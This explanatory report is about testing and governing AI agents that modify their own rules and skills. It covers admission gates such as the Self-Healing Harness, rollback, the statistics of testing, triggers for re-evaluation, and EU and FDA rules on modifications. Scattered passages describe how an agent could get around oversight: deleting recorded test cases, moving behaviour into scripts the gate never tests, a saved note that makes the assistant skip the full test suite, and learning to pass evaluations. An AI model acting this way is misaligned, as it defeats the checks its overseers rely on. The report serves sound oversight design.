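| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 57.5% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 78.8% |

The fixed library from earlier tasks did best with all three models, which suggests that an agent doesn't need to change during use to benefit from experience. But that library had an advantage because it came from a related benchmark, while the two updating methods started with no skills. Two of the three models scored lower with ungated updates than without skills, and none did with gated updates. Many of the differences are small. For GPT-5.5, gated updates added four successes in 445 attempts.

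The public library lowered GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tasks from 72.1% to 62.1%, so an approved list can also make an agent perform worse. A gate that tests only for success could accept harmful procedures like those that agents saved in *Practice Makes Unsafe*.

A company can set a different policy for each part of the configuration. For the coding assistant, it could reasonably prohibit changes to the harness and permissions, restrict skills to an approved list, and send new standing instructions through a gate. The assistant could keep ordinary notes freely, with daily snapshots. The company could then stop relying on text for the behaviour it cares about most. If the harness ran the full tests before every save, Monday's note could no longer switch them off, and nobody would need to review the note.

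## How can a change be tested before the agent keeps it?

Before an agent keeps a change, a program outside the agent can test the change on recorded tasks and compare the results with earlier ones. This check, an admission gate, needs both tasks the agent used to do well and tasks it failed, because a change can fix one problem and cause another.

Some checks examine only the text of a change. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes systems in which a second language model reads each proposed skill, an engineer approves it, or a program translates it into formal rules and looks for forbidden sequences of actions. Other systems run the skill's code against unit tests in a sandbox. Examining the text takes little effort, but it can miss what a change does in use.

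A gate can also restrict how an agent stores information. Chen and colleagues distinguish between storing a statement with its source and accepting it as a standing instruction. The coding assistant could remember that a help page described the "exports" folder as temporary, without saving an instruction to empty the folder.

### How the Self-Healing Harness tests a rule

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, apply regression testing to rules that an agent writes for itself. Their system is an extra layer around an ordinary agent whose model stays fixed. The agent can write rules, but it has no tools for editing the gate, the scoring program or the recorded cases. One cycle has five steps:

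1. *Detect.* After each turn, the system scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It reacts if ten turns bring no gain of at least 0.02 while the best score is below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. A low score alone is not enough, because an agent halfway through a long task has naturally completed little.
2. *Record.* The system then checks the agent's latest tool calls. If they confirm a fault, it saves the session as a case that it can run again and posts a notice for the agent.
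3. *Propose.* The agent reads the notice, inspects the record and writes a rule to prevent the fault.
4. *Replay.* The system runs up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases with the new rule in place. A protected case is a recorded session in which the agent did well on at least one metric.
5. *Decide.* The system compares the new scores with the recorded ones, and accepts or rejects the rule.

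Let Δ(i, j) be the new score minus the recorded score for case i on metric j, and let g be the metric that the rule should improve. The system accepts the rule if

Δ(i, g) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case i, and

Δ(i, j) > −0.05 for every replayed case i and every metric j.

Suppose the coding assistant often runs out of turns and proposes a rule to combine several commands into one call. In a replayed failure, the rule raises the assistant's task-completion score from 0.40 to 0.62, and this gain of 0.22 meets the first condition. In a protected case, however, the accuracy of its tool calls falls from 0.90 to 0.82. This drop of 0.08 is too large, so the system rejects the rule. A gate that averaged the two changes would have accepted it, because the average is a gain of 0.07. The Self-Healing Harness would have accepted the rule if the accuracy had fallen only to 0.86.

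A proposed rule already influences the agent during testing, so the rule can cause harm before the gate determines whether it persists across tasks.

### Why 55% of rejections is not 55% of proposals

Tayebati and colleagues tested four models on tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), and airline and retail customer service (both from τ²-bench). Each model did each set of tasks with and without the extra layer, which gave 16 matched pairs.

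The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the system accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replays accounted for 383 of the rejections. Of these 383 rules, 211 (55%) improved the result on the failed case that prompted them but harmed a protected case. The other 172 did not improve the result on the failed case.

The 211 rules are 55% of those that the system rejected after replay. They are about 26% of all decisions based on replay, which include the 420 rules that passed, and 9% of all proposals, which include rules that the system judged in other ways. Most of the agents' rules therefore did no detected damage, but a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted 211 rules that did.

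The real share of harmful rules could be higher, because the system replays at most two protected cases. If a rule breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, a test on two randomly chosen cases will miss the damage about 90% of the time.

Some of the 211 rules may also have been harmless. Each case runs only once with the new rule, and an agent's scores vary from run to run. Five cases with four metrics each give 20 scores that could drop. If each score had an independent 2% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck alone, the system would reject a harmless rule about 33% of the time. The researchers did not repeat the replays to see how often the verdict would change.

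The paper attributes the remaining 679 rejections to a weaker test called a forward trial. When the system cannot replay a case, it watches the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure becomes less common. But the paper's logs contain only 439 forward-trial events on the benchmarks where rejections occurred, so it is not entirely clear how many rejections came from each test.

A forward trial includes no protected cases, so it cannot detect damage elsewhere. It is also easy to pass. If the system has no earlier sessions for comparison, it uses a past failure rate of 100%, so a useless rule for a failure that occurs in half of all sessions would pass 87.5% of the time. The rule fails only if the problem appears in all three trial sessions. The Terminal-Bench experiments had to use forward trials because each replay would have required rebuilding the task's environment. The system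 accepted all 70 rules that agents proposed in those experiments.

### What the gate cost and what it gained

Average task scores were higher with the extra layer in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of tasks that agents completed on all four attempts was also higher in 12 pairs and unchanged in the other four. Only two of the 95% confidence intervals for the score gains excluded zero. In the larger of those two comparisons, which used 166 AppWorld tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723.

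Gains in all sixteen pairs would be unlikely if the layer had no effect, although the pairs share tasks and are not independent. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of writing rules, because no group of agents kept its rules without testing them first. Tayebati and colleagues name such a group as the main comparison missing from their study.

The layer raised the cost of running the models by 72%, from $177 to $304. It also slowed the agents, because they waited for the scoring program after every turn. According to the paper, tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long, but its detailed figures range from 2 to almost 9 times. A company could accept that delay for work that runs overnight, but probably not for an assistant that a programmer is waiting for.

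### Rules that pass separately but fail together

On AppWorld, GPT-5.6-Luna gradually lost the advantage it got from the extra layer. It scored 0.017 higher with the layer than without it in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Meanwhile, the average number of accepted rules grew from 13 to 70, and the model's input per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the ordinary agent.

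All of those rules had passed the gate. The gate tests each new rule together with those already in use, but on at most five cases. Two rules may conflict in a situation the cases don't cover, or a long list of rules may distract the model from the task. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

This decline is one example rather than a general pattern, as the advantage grew in three of the five combinations of model and benchmark with suitable data. If the five trends were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one being as statistically significant as this decline through luck. GPT-5.6-Terra collected 47 rules on the same tasks and stayed ahead of the ordinary agent throughout.

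The system has a second check for problems of this kind. It replays all the recorded cases with the full set of accepted rules and reports a failure if any score drops by 0.05 or more. The check missed the decline, possibly because it replays only sessions that once contained a fault, whereas the decline covered all the tasks. The average loss was also below the 0.05 threshold. And if the cause was distraction, replaying an old session might not recreate the mix of rules and search results that distracted the model.

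To catch a gradual decline, a company could regularly run the agent on a random sample of ordinary tasks, once with its accumulated rules and once without them. If the rules no longer helped, the company could remove some and repeat the comparison.

### Testing first or rolling back later

A company could instead install every change and undo those that turn out badly. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* compares the two approaches on a simulated two-armed robot fitting a peg into a hole. The robot's skills are neural networks that continue to train, so the results apply only indirectly to written skills.

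Each run had 13 rounds of training, and each round produced a new version of the skills. In three of the rounds, the researchers replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise. They made four runs with each of these policies:

| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average loss of reward when a damaged version arrived | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every version | None | 14.5% | None measured |
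| Gate: test old and new versions 30 times each, and install the new one if its reward is within 10% of the old one's | 12 of 12, before use | No loss | Rejected 22.5% of undamaged versions |
| Rollback: install every version, and undo it if reward falls more than 15% below the recent median | 9 of 12, after use | 17.6% | No false alarms |

The gate rejected every damaged version, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had chosen enough noise to push those versions past its limit. The damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of their reward in the tests. The rate at which the gate rejected undamaged versions is more informative, though some of those versions may have been worse than their predecessors. That rate was zero in two runs, and 40% and 50% in the others.

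In one run, rollback missed all three damaged versions because their losses of 6.0% to 13.4% were below its 15% threshold. A further test with milder damage confirmed that losses this small don't trigger it. Rollback also didn't shorten the bad periods, since performance recovered after about one more round of training with or without it. Rollback would probably help more with a written skill, which stays faulty until someone removes it.

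The gate also lets small losses through, and these can accumulate. It accepts a version up to 10% worse than the current one, then compares the next version with that worse one. Five successive losses of 9% would all pass and leave 62% of the original reward. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on medical prediction models that calls this problem "bio-creep". The Self-Healing Harness avoids the problem on its recorded cases by always comparing new scores with the original ones.

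Testing first is the better default, with rollback as a backup, since it can stop a bad change before anyone depends on it.

### Changes that start switched off

A change is easiest to undo when switching it off restores the earlier behaviour exactly. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for RATs, an agent that writes programs to control a simulated robot arm. Between runs, a separate coding agent studies the failures and writes improvements to RATs' skills, each with a switch that is off by default. Each improvement must pass unit tests, and with its switch off, the system must match the previous version byte for byte. The researchers then decide which switches to turn on, and in one round they chose 41 of 55.

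RegHarness also has a gate within each task. It tests every step of a plan from a fresh copy of the scene, and keeps the step only if two model-based checks approve it. The researchers tested the improved skills and the step checks separately and together on 180 trials:

| | Original control loop | With step checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original skills | 71 successes | 105 successes |
| Improved skills | 135 successes | 158 successes |

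The improved skills contributed more than the step checks, but the results don't show how much the researchers' selection mattered, because no trial used all the proposed switches. RATs already had a mode for testing steps from a fresh scene. That mode keeps an unverified step when it runs out of attempts, and it succeeded in only 46 trials. The two modes differ in other ways too, but the low success count is consistent with the view that retrying a step helps little if the agent can keep a faulty one.

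The byte-for-byte comparison does not guarantee how the agent will behave with the switch on. Testing in fresh copies of the scene also requires a simulator. The coding assistant could test a change to its code in a copy of the project, but it would need a fake mail server to test a skill that sends email.

### How many runs does a reliable test need?

Five replays can reveal a severe fault, but a small loss of reliability takes far more evidence. Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂. With independent runs, a two-sided test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the number of runs for each version is about

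n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives about 1,090 runs per version, or 2,180 in total. At five minutes a run, the test would occupy one machine for more than a week. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 |
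| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | About 25,600 |

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If 7% of all tasks succeed only with the old version and 2% succeed only with the new one, about 280 tasks are enough to detect the drop of 5 percentage points. This reduction depends on the two versions usually getting the same result. If their results on a task vary independently, the test again needs almost 1,100 tasks.

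Few companies would pay for a test of this size each time an assistant saves a note. One alternative is to accept a change provisionally and collect evidence as the agent works. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes how the Zep system labels a skill "provisional" when one group of related attempts supports it and "corroborated" when two or more do. Verified failures lower its rank in searches, and a person must approve the skill before agents in another workspace can use it.

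Evidence from ordinary use has a different weakness. If agents use a skill mostly on easy tasks, its success rate will be high even if the skill doesn't help. *Learning by Doing* therefore concludes that only a controlled evaluation can estimate what a skill contributes.

### Why repeated tests need a stricter standard

The more changes an agent proposes, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass the test. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64% of the time. Checking the results of a single test repeatedly while it is still running causes a similar problem. If a change has no effect, an evaluator who checks the results at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as a standard 5% test is significant, will still find a difference about 19% of the time.

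Wu and colleagues measured this effect in a simple system that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. The system adopted any setting that did better in a comparison on eight randomly drawn problems. Within 40 rounds, it had adopted at least one setting that brought no real improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated histories, though some of those settings may have been as good as the ones they replaced rather than worse.

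An agent that reuses the same test tasks may keep a change that helps only on those tasks. In one phase of *SkillSpec* (2026), each new version of a skill runs once on a fixed set of tasks and replaces the old version if it scores higher. A version can also win by luck, and later versions must then beat that lucky score.

Statisticians can limit the total error by dividing an error budget among the tests. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of ever approving a change that brings no improvement. Wu and colleagues give test number k the share

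α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)]

However many tests there are, their allowed chances of error never add up to more than the total error budget, δ. If δ is 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of error and the tenth about 0.045%.

A betting method lets the evaluator check a test's results at any time. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets half of the current total on the new version in every comparison. The total is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new version succeeds, halves if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Let α(k) be the allowed chance of wrongly accepting the kth change. If the new version is no better, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α(k) dollars is at most α(k), so the evaluator can stop and accept the change as soon as the total reaches that amount. The first change needs at least 10 wins to reach $40, and the tenth needs at least 19 to reach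 $2,200, with more wins needed for every loss.

### What an anytime-valid certificate guarantees

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on work by Wu and colleagues to control an agent's changes to its own harness. "Anytime-valid" means that the evidence remains valid whenever someone checks it. The system issues a certificate for every proposed change, which records the decision, the test results and the part of the error budget used.

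The guarantee limits the chance that the gate will ever approve a bad change, however many changes the agent proposes. In Sengupta's version, a bad change is one that reduces the average score by more than a set tolerance, so changes that cause smaller losses can still pass. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent will improve, since a gate that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

The test also depends on several assumptions. The scoring program must stay the same and measure what people care about. Each test needs new evidence from tasks that represent the agent's real work. The system must install the exact version that passed, and restarting the program must not reset the error budget.

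The hardest assumption to meet is that the tasks stay representative, because changing an agent can alter the tasks it later receives. Sengupta's gate subtracts a correction for this effect, but the correction depends on how strongly changes to the agent alter its tasks, which nobody can reliably estimate while the agent is running. Sengupta therefore calls the guarantee for a self-changing agent an open conjecture, although other researchers have proved results for the individual statistical methods.

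The experiments provide little evidence that the gate is useful. In the run that tested it, the gate accepted no changes, yet the agent solved 36 of 52 programming problems, compared with 29 for an agent in the same configuration without the gate. Sengupta attributes this difference of 7 to chance, but presents the complete system's smaller gain of 5 over the same control, with 34 problems solved, as a real effect. Sengupta switched the gate off in the main runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the system's other scheduled methods combined.

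### What can a gate miss?

A gate can detect regressions only in the behaviour it tests. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about company filings, uses a stricter rule than the Self-Healing Harness. A new skill must improve results on its target questions without turning any correct answer in a protected set into a wrong one. The gate also includes questions outside the skill's purpose, to check that the skill doesn't activate on them.

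A gate that allows no losses can reject harmless changes when an agent's answers vary between runs. If an unchanged agent has a 98% chance of repeating each correct answer, it has only a 36% chance of repeating all 50 answers in a protected set. A gate that ran each question once would therefore reject about two-thirds of harmless changes.

The scores can also be wrong. While developing the Self-Healing Harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models they used as judges marked agents down for reading notices and rules, which is harmless. The judges did this in 14% of a sample of their explanations, and 31 scores of zero were errors. Clearer instructions to the judges reduced the share to 0.17% and the number of wrong zeros to one. People had to read the explanations to find this fault, because the gate would have treated the low scores as real failures.

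Measuring too few things can also make a bad change look good. The robot study tested a safety filter that removed at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks, mostly by preventing the robot from moving. The robot completed no tasks. A gate that counted only violations would have approved the filter. The coding assistant's gate should therefore measure whether the assistant finishes its work as well as whether it avoids deleting the wrong files.

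An agent that writes its own tests can influence the result, even unintentionally. Sengupta's system also has an agent write tests from the description of a software fault, but it accepts a test only if the test fails on the unrepaired code. This requirement would exclude EvoMap's meaningless tests, but it doesn't ensure that a test covers the whole fault, so Sengupta uses separate tests for the final measurement.

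The Self-Healing Harness assumes that the agent does not try to get around the gate. A coding assistant with a shell might do so by deleting recorded cases or by putting the same behaviour in a script, which a gate for written rules would never test.

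## When does a changed agent need a new evaluation or approval?

An admission gate tests one change at a time, often on only a few cases. An agent can therefore pass every test and still end up far from the version the company evaluated, so at some point someone has to test the whole agent again. In regulated fields, the agent may also need a new approval. The need for approval is separate from the need for testing, because a law can require a new approval for an agent that still behaves well, or none for one that has become worse.

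Ideally, evaluators would test an agent after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that change often and differently for each user. A company therefore needs triggers, which are rules for when to start a new evaluation.

### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, such as every 30 days | Changes that nobody recorded, including new code behind a remote tool | Harm that occurs before the next evaluation |
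| A new tool or permission | A new power, such as access to email | New instructions for using a power the agent already has |
| A new source of skills | Skills from a publisher that the company has not checked | Harmful updates from a known publisher, and skills that the agent writes itself |
| Measured drift | A change in behaviour, whatever caused it | Behaviour that the test doesn't measure |
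| An incident | Harm that every test missed | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

In the twelve-day example, the coding assistant installed a skill on day 3, the skill's publisher changed it on day 9, and the assistant emailed 400 customers by mistake on day 12. A 30-day evaluation would have come too late, and a rule about new tools or permissions would not have applied, because the assistant could already send email.

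A rule that required a test for each new source would have led to one on day 3, when the skill was harmless. The publisher was the same on day 9, so the rule would have led to another test then only if it treated every new hash as a new source. A drift test would have found the problem only if it included a task about release notes. The incident would have prompted an evaluation that could protect other customers, but not those 400.

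Monday's note about the slow tests is harder to catch because it adds no tool and comes from no outside source. It might not cause a recognisable incident for months, because a fault in the code doesn't show which test the assistant skipped. Regularly checking whether the assistant still runs the full tests would catch it.

To use drift as a trigger, a company has to decide how to measure it. It is better to compare behaviour than files, because a small edit can matter more than a large one. Let R(j, t) be the rate at which the agent shows behaviour j at time t, such as running the full tests or asking before it deletes a file. The drift since release is then

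D(t) = the largest value of |R(j, t) − R(j, 0)| over all measured behaviours j

and the company starts a full evaluation when D(t) exceeds a limit.

A strict limit causes false alarms. Suppose the assistant ran the full tests in 98% of cases at release. The company now checks 50 cases every day, and its limit is a drop of 5 percentage points from that rate. An unchanged assistant would exceed the limit by chance on about 1.8% of days, and would have about a 42% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. The company could avoid most of these alarms by repeating the 50 cases before starting the full evaluation.

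The coding assistant needs more than one trigger for re-evaluation. Under a reasonable policy, the company would test it whenever it gains a permission, a tool or a skill with a new hash, check a few important behaviors every day, and repeat the full evaluation every month. After an incident, the company would test every assistant that has the same skill.

### How many agents to test

A company with a large fleet can test a random sample instead of every agent. If a share f of the agents has a fault, the chance that a sample of n agents contains at least one of them is

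1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding a case, the sample needs at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

agents. For a fault in 2% of agents, this gives 148.3, so the company must test 149. The formula assumes that the fleet is very large. If exactly 20 of 1,000 agents have the fault, 138 are enough, because the company never tests the same agent twice.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluation always detects the fault. If it detects only half of the faulty agents, the company needs to test 299 agents. If a faulty assistant skips the full tests in 20% of coding tasks, an evaluation with ten coding tasks would detect about 89% of faulty assistants, and the company would need to test 167.

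A sample can miss faults in the fleet. If one agent in a fleet of 1,000 had learned to delete shared files, the company would have to test 950 agents for a 95% chance of finding it. The result also describes the fleet only on the day of the test. Testing 149 agents on 50 tasks, with three runs of each task, takes 22,350 runs, so few companies would repeat the test every day.

An inventory of hashes can reduce the work by showing which agents share a skill. Random sampling is more useful for finding faults in private notes, which differ between agents. The sample must be random across the whole fleet, because 149 assistants from one customer may all have learned from the same projects.

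### Simulating many histories before release

A fleet sample finds faults that agents already have. To find out in advance what an agent might become, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose "trajectory elicitation sandboxes", in which many copies of a system live through different simulated histories. For the coding assistant, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluators start many copies from the release configuration.
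2. Each copy receives a different series of tasks. The evaluators can write the series in advance, use simulated programmers who react to the assistant's work, or let the assistant choose its next task.
3. After each task, the copy receives feedback from fixed rules, a simulated person or its own review, and updates its notes and skills as it would in use.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test the copy's abilities and habits.
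5. They record how the results change and how many copies become unsafe.

Step 4 includes switching off learning because an agent could otherwise learn from the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system under continuous evaluation might learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. If an agent stores what it learns in files, evaluators can test a copy and then delete it.

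If the evaluators run 200 copies through 30 simulated days and none of them starts to skip the full tests, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar histories would lead to that habit. They can infer little from this about other kinds of histories, such as those in which somebody deliberately misleads the assistant. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation.

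Another problem is that a system may settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. These patterns are called attractors in dynamical systems theory. For example, if an assistant notes that quick tests are enough, it will run only those, see few failures and have no reason to revise the note. Another copy that finds a serious bug with the full tests may keep running them indefinitely. Evaluators can prove that a bad pattern exists by finding one simulated history that leads to it, but they cannot rule one out with any finite number of good histories.

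### Forecasting where an agent is heading

Sandbox records could also train a monitor to forecast the agent's later behaviour. Each training example would contain the agent's state at one time, the tasks it did next and its measured behaviour after those tasks.

On day 5, the monitor might estimate a 30% chance that by day 20 the coding assistant will have stopped asking before deletions. The company could then inspect the assistant's notes before anything went wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues want these estimates to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the agents given a 30% forecast do change in that way. The monitor should also report when an agent is becoming harder to predict, or when its recent inputs look like an attempt to manipulate it.

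Forecasts are possible only if agents with similar starting points and experiences remain similar, at least for a while. One proposed remedy is to design learning so that differences shrink. Let d measure the distance between two states of an agent, z and z′. An update rule U is contractive if, for some number c below 1,

d(U(z), U(z′)) ≤ c × d(z, z′)

when both copies receive the same input. With c = 0.9, a difference between two copies would shrink to about 4% of its original size after 30 updates. It is hard to see how to give this property to an agent that writes its own instructions, because adding the word "never" to a sentence can reverse its effect.

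Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest two simpler measures. First, a developer can stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. If forecasts for the coding assistant were reliable for 20 days, it would stop saving notes on day 20 until someone had evaluated it. Second, a circuit-breaker would pause or reverse learning earlier if the monitor's forecasts became too uncertain.

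### Drift limits, logs and continuing certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four measures for models whose weights change in use. Developers would keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluate it automatically if it went further. They would also log what it learned and separate the components responsible for safety from those that adapt. Regulators would replace one-time approval with continuing certification, based on a real-time view of the model's behaviour.

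A company can separate the fixed parts of an agent from the parts that change more easily in files, which it can make read-only, than in weights, because a neural network has no internal protection against later training changing the weights responsible for refusals. But read-only rules do not guarantee that the agent will behave the same way, because the model reads them together with its notes, which can change.

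The same article suggests checking a model's internal mechanisms, for example by identifying 50 features that produce refusals and confirming after each update that they are still there. Developers do not yet have tools that can do this for a changing model. The method would also be less useful for agents whose weights stay fixed, because their refusal mechanisms would pass the check every time, even if an agent's memories made it less likely to refuse.

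The proposals differ in how much anyone has tried them:

| Proposal | Related work so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes with many histories | Experiments with fixed sequences of tasks, such as *Practice Makes Unsafe* | Long histories with realistic users |
| Forecasting monitors | A model by Bigelow and colleagues of how a language model's behaviour changes within its context | Forecasts for agents with stored notes and skills |
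| Drift limits | Score limits for single changes, as in the Self-Healing Harness | An agreed measure for the whole agent |
| Update logs | Version histories and records of configurations | Evidence of how each logged change affects behaviour |
| Separate fixed and adaptable parts | Gates and files that the agent cannot edit | Separation within a model's weights |
| Continuing certification | Related proposals for medical devices | A working procedure for agents |

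A company can adopt update logs and protected files now, since both are ordinary engineering. Sandboxes are a realistic next step because researchers have already built smaller versions. Forecasting monitors and continuing certification are still mainly ideas, and neither should be a company's only reason to let an agent change freely.

### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and to repeat it after certain changes. High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and the safety components of some regulated products. The coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but it could if the company used it to rank job applicants.

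The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, explains that this means a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

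Under the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most of the listed systems themselves, including those for hiring. When one of these systems needs a new assessment, the provider repeats its own check instead of seeking approval from an outside body.

Article 43 also makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes them. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording more naturally describes a system that gets better at an existing job than one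 that takes on a new job.

CERRE illustrates the boundary with software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer also used it to choose staff for promotion, gave it attendance records and added video analysis, the changes would probably be a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear, such as retraining the software on the past year's applications or replacing the underlying model. The employer might also adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page, which would change no code or training data but could change who gets an interview.

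Changes to an agent's tools and harness can require a new evaluation or approval. CERRE recommends that official guidelines cover new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that unlock new abilities. The Commission's AI Office was still developing those guidelines in June 2026, so this was not settled law. CERRE's project received support or input from companies with an interest in the rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

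A new assessment does not have to repeat every test. The EU's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer reuse tests of aspects that a modification did not affect. This works for a machine with a new door, since the engineers can tell that the motor is the same. The approach is harder to apply to an agent, because a new skill can affect how it uses every other tool.

### Gaps in the EU rules for agents

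The rules compare a changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose assistant may never have had a conformity assessment, in which case there is nothing to compare it with. CERRE also asks who is responsible if such an assistant, connected to a company's information systems, begins to do high-risk work that nobody assigned it. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that a person or company chose the new purpose.

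A change to one system can also affect another that relies on it. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it on newer patients under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the second system now receives estimates outside the range on which its provider tested it, so its alarms may become less reliable. Both providers may have followed the rules, but neither assessed this change to the hospital's combined system. The same could happen to an agent that relies on another agent's reports.

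The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The provisions on classification, requirements and providers' duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product legislation. The new dates do not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

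A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The provision doesn't specify who must make the change, so an agent that substantially rewrote its own workflow might bring an older system under the Act without any decision by its provider.

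### Approved plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise future changes to a device when it authorises the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan and, if the FDA authorises it, can make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts.

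The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. For software that estimates the risks of surgery, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model every year on data from recent patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update. In this example, it might require the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one for every age group.

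The *impact assessment* compares the benefits of the changes with their risks, and describes how the protocol controls those risks and how the changes might affect one another.

If the retrained model fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover falls under the FDA's ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

The plan resembles the AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance, but the FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it. In the EU, a provider of hiring software assesses its own plan. EU providers also have a reason to define the planned changes broadly, since the scope of the initial assessment determines how much reassessment is necessary later, according to CERRE.

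### Can a provider plan for a stranger's skill?

Suppose a hiring agent searches a public registry and installs, from a publisher that nobody at the company knows, a skill for summarising job applications. The provider could not have described this particular skill in the initial assessment, because it may not have existed yet.

The provider could have described a class of skills instead. For example, the assessment might allow text-only skills that summarise applications, if they use no new data or tools and pass fixed tests for accuracy and equal treatment. A skill within these limits can reasonably be considered a change determined in advance under the AI Act, since it only alters how the agent carries out an existing function. But one could also argue that the provider determined only the conditions in advance, not the change itself. The wording of Article 43 doesn't settle which reading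 is correct. A skill that added video analysis would fall outside the limits on either reading.

An FDA plan leaves less room for an agent to adopt skills it finds online. The guidance calls for specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and "useful skills that the agent finds online" is not specific. A manufacturer could perhaps plan to choose among skills of a narrowly defined type and test each one under the protocol, but then the manufacturer, not the agent, would be adopting the skills.

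In both systems, a provider can't rely on an advance plan for an agent that can install any skill it finds. At best, the provider can plan the limits and tests, and keep each skill from taking effect until it passes them.

### AI developers' own rules

Developers of the most capable models also publish frameworks that set out when they will test for dangerous capabilities. Earlier editions show three kinds of trigger:

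- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 version, called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation were also enough.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agentic systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. It also covered significant changes in how a model was deployed, if they meant that the existing reports no longer reasonably applied.
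- Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

These editions are evidence of how developers have approached the problem, but they may not reflect the commitments that bind developers in October 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs, so anyone relying on such a commitment would need to check the version in force.

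Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 rules, a better harness could help trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's rule counted it among the improvements that accumulate over six months, while OpenAI's depended on whether the change was significant enough that the old reports no longer applied. Both rules dealt with large increases in what a model could do. A note that made one customer's assistant skip its tests would not have met either threshold, so the company that runs the assistant needs its own triggers for a new evaluation or approval.
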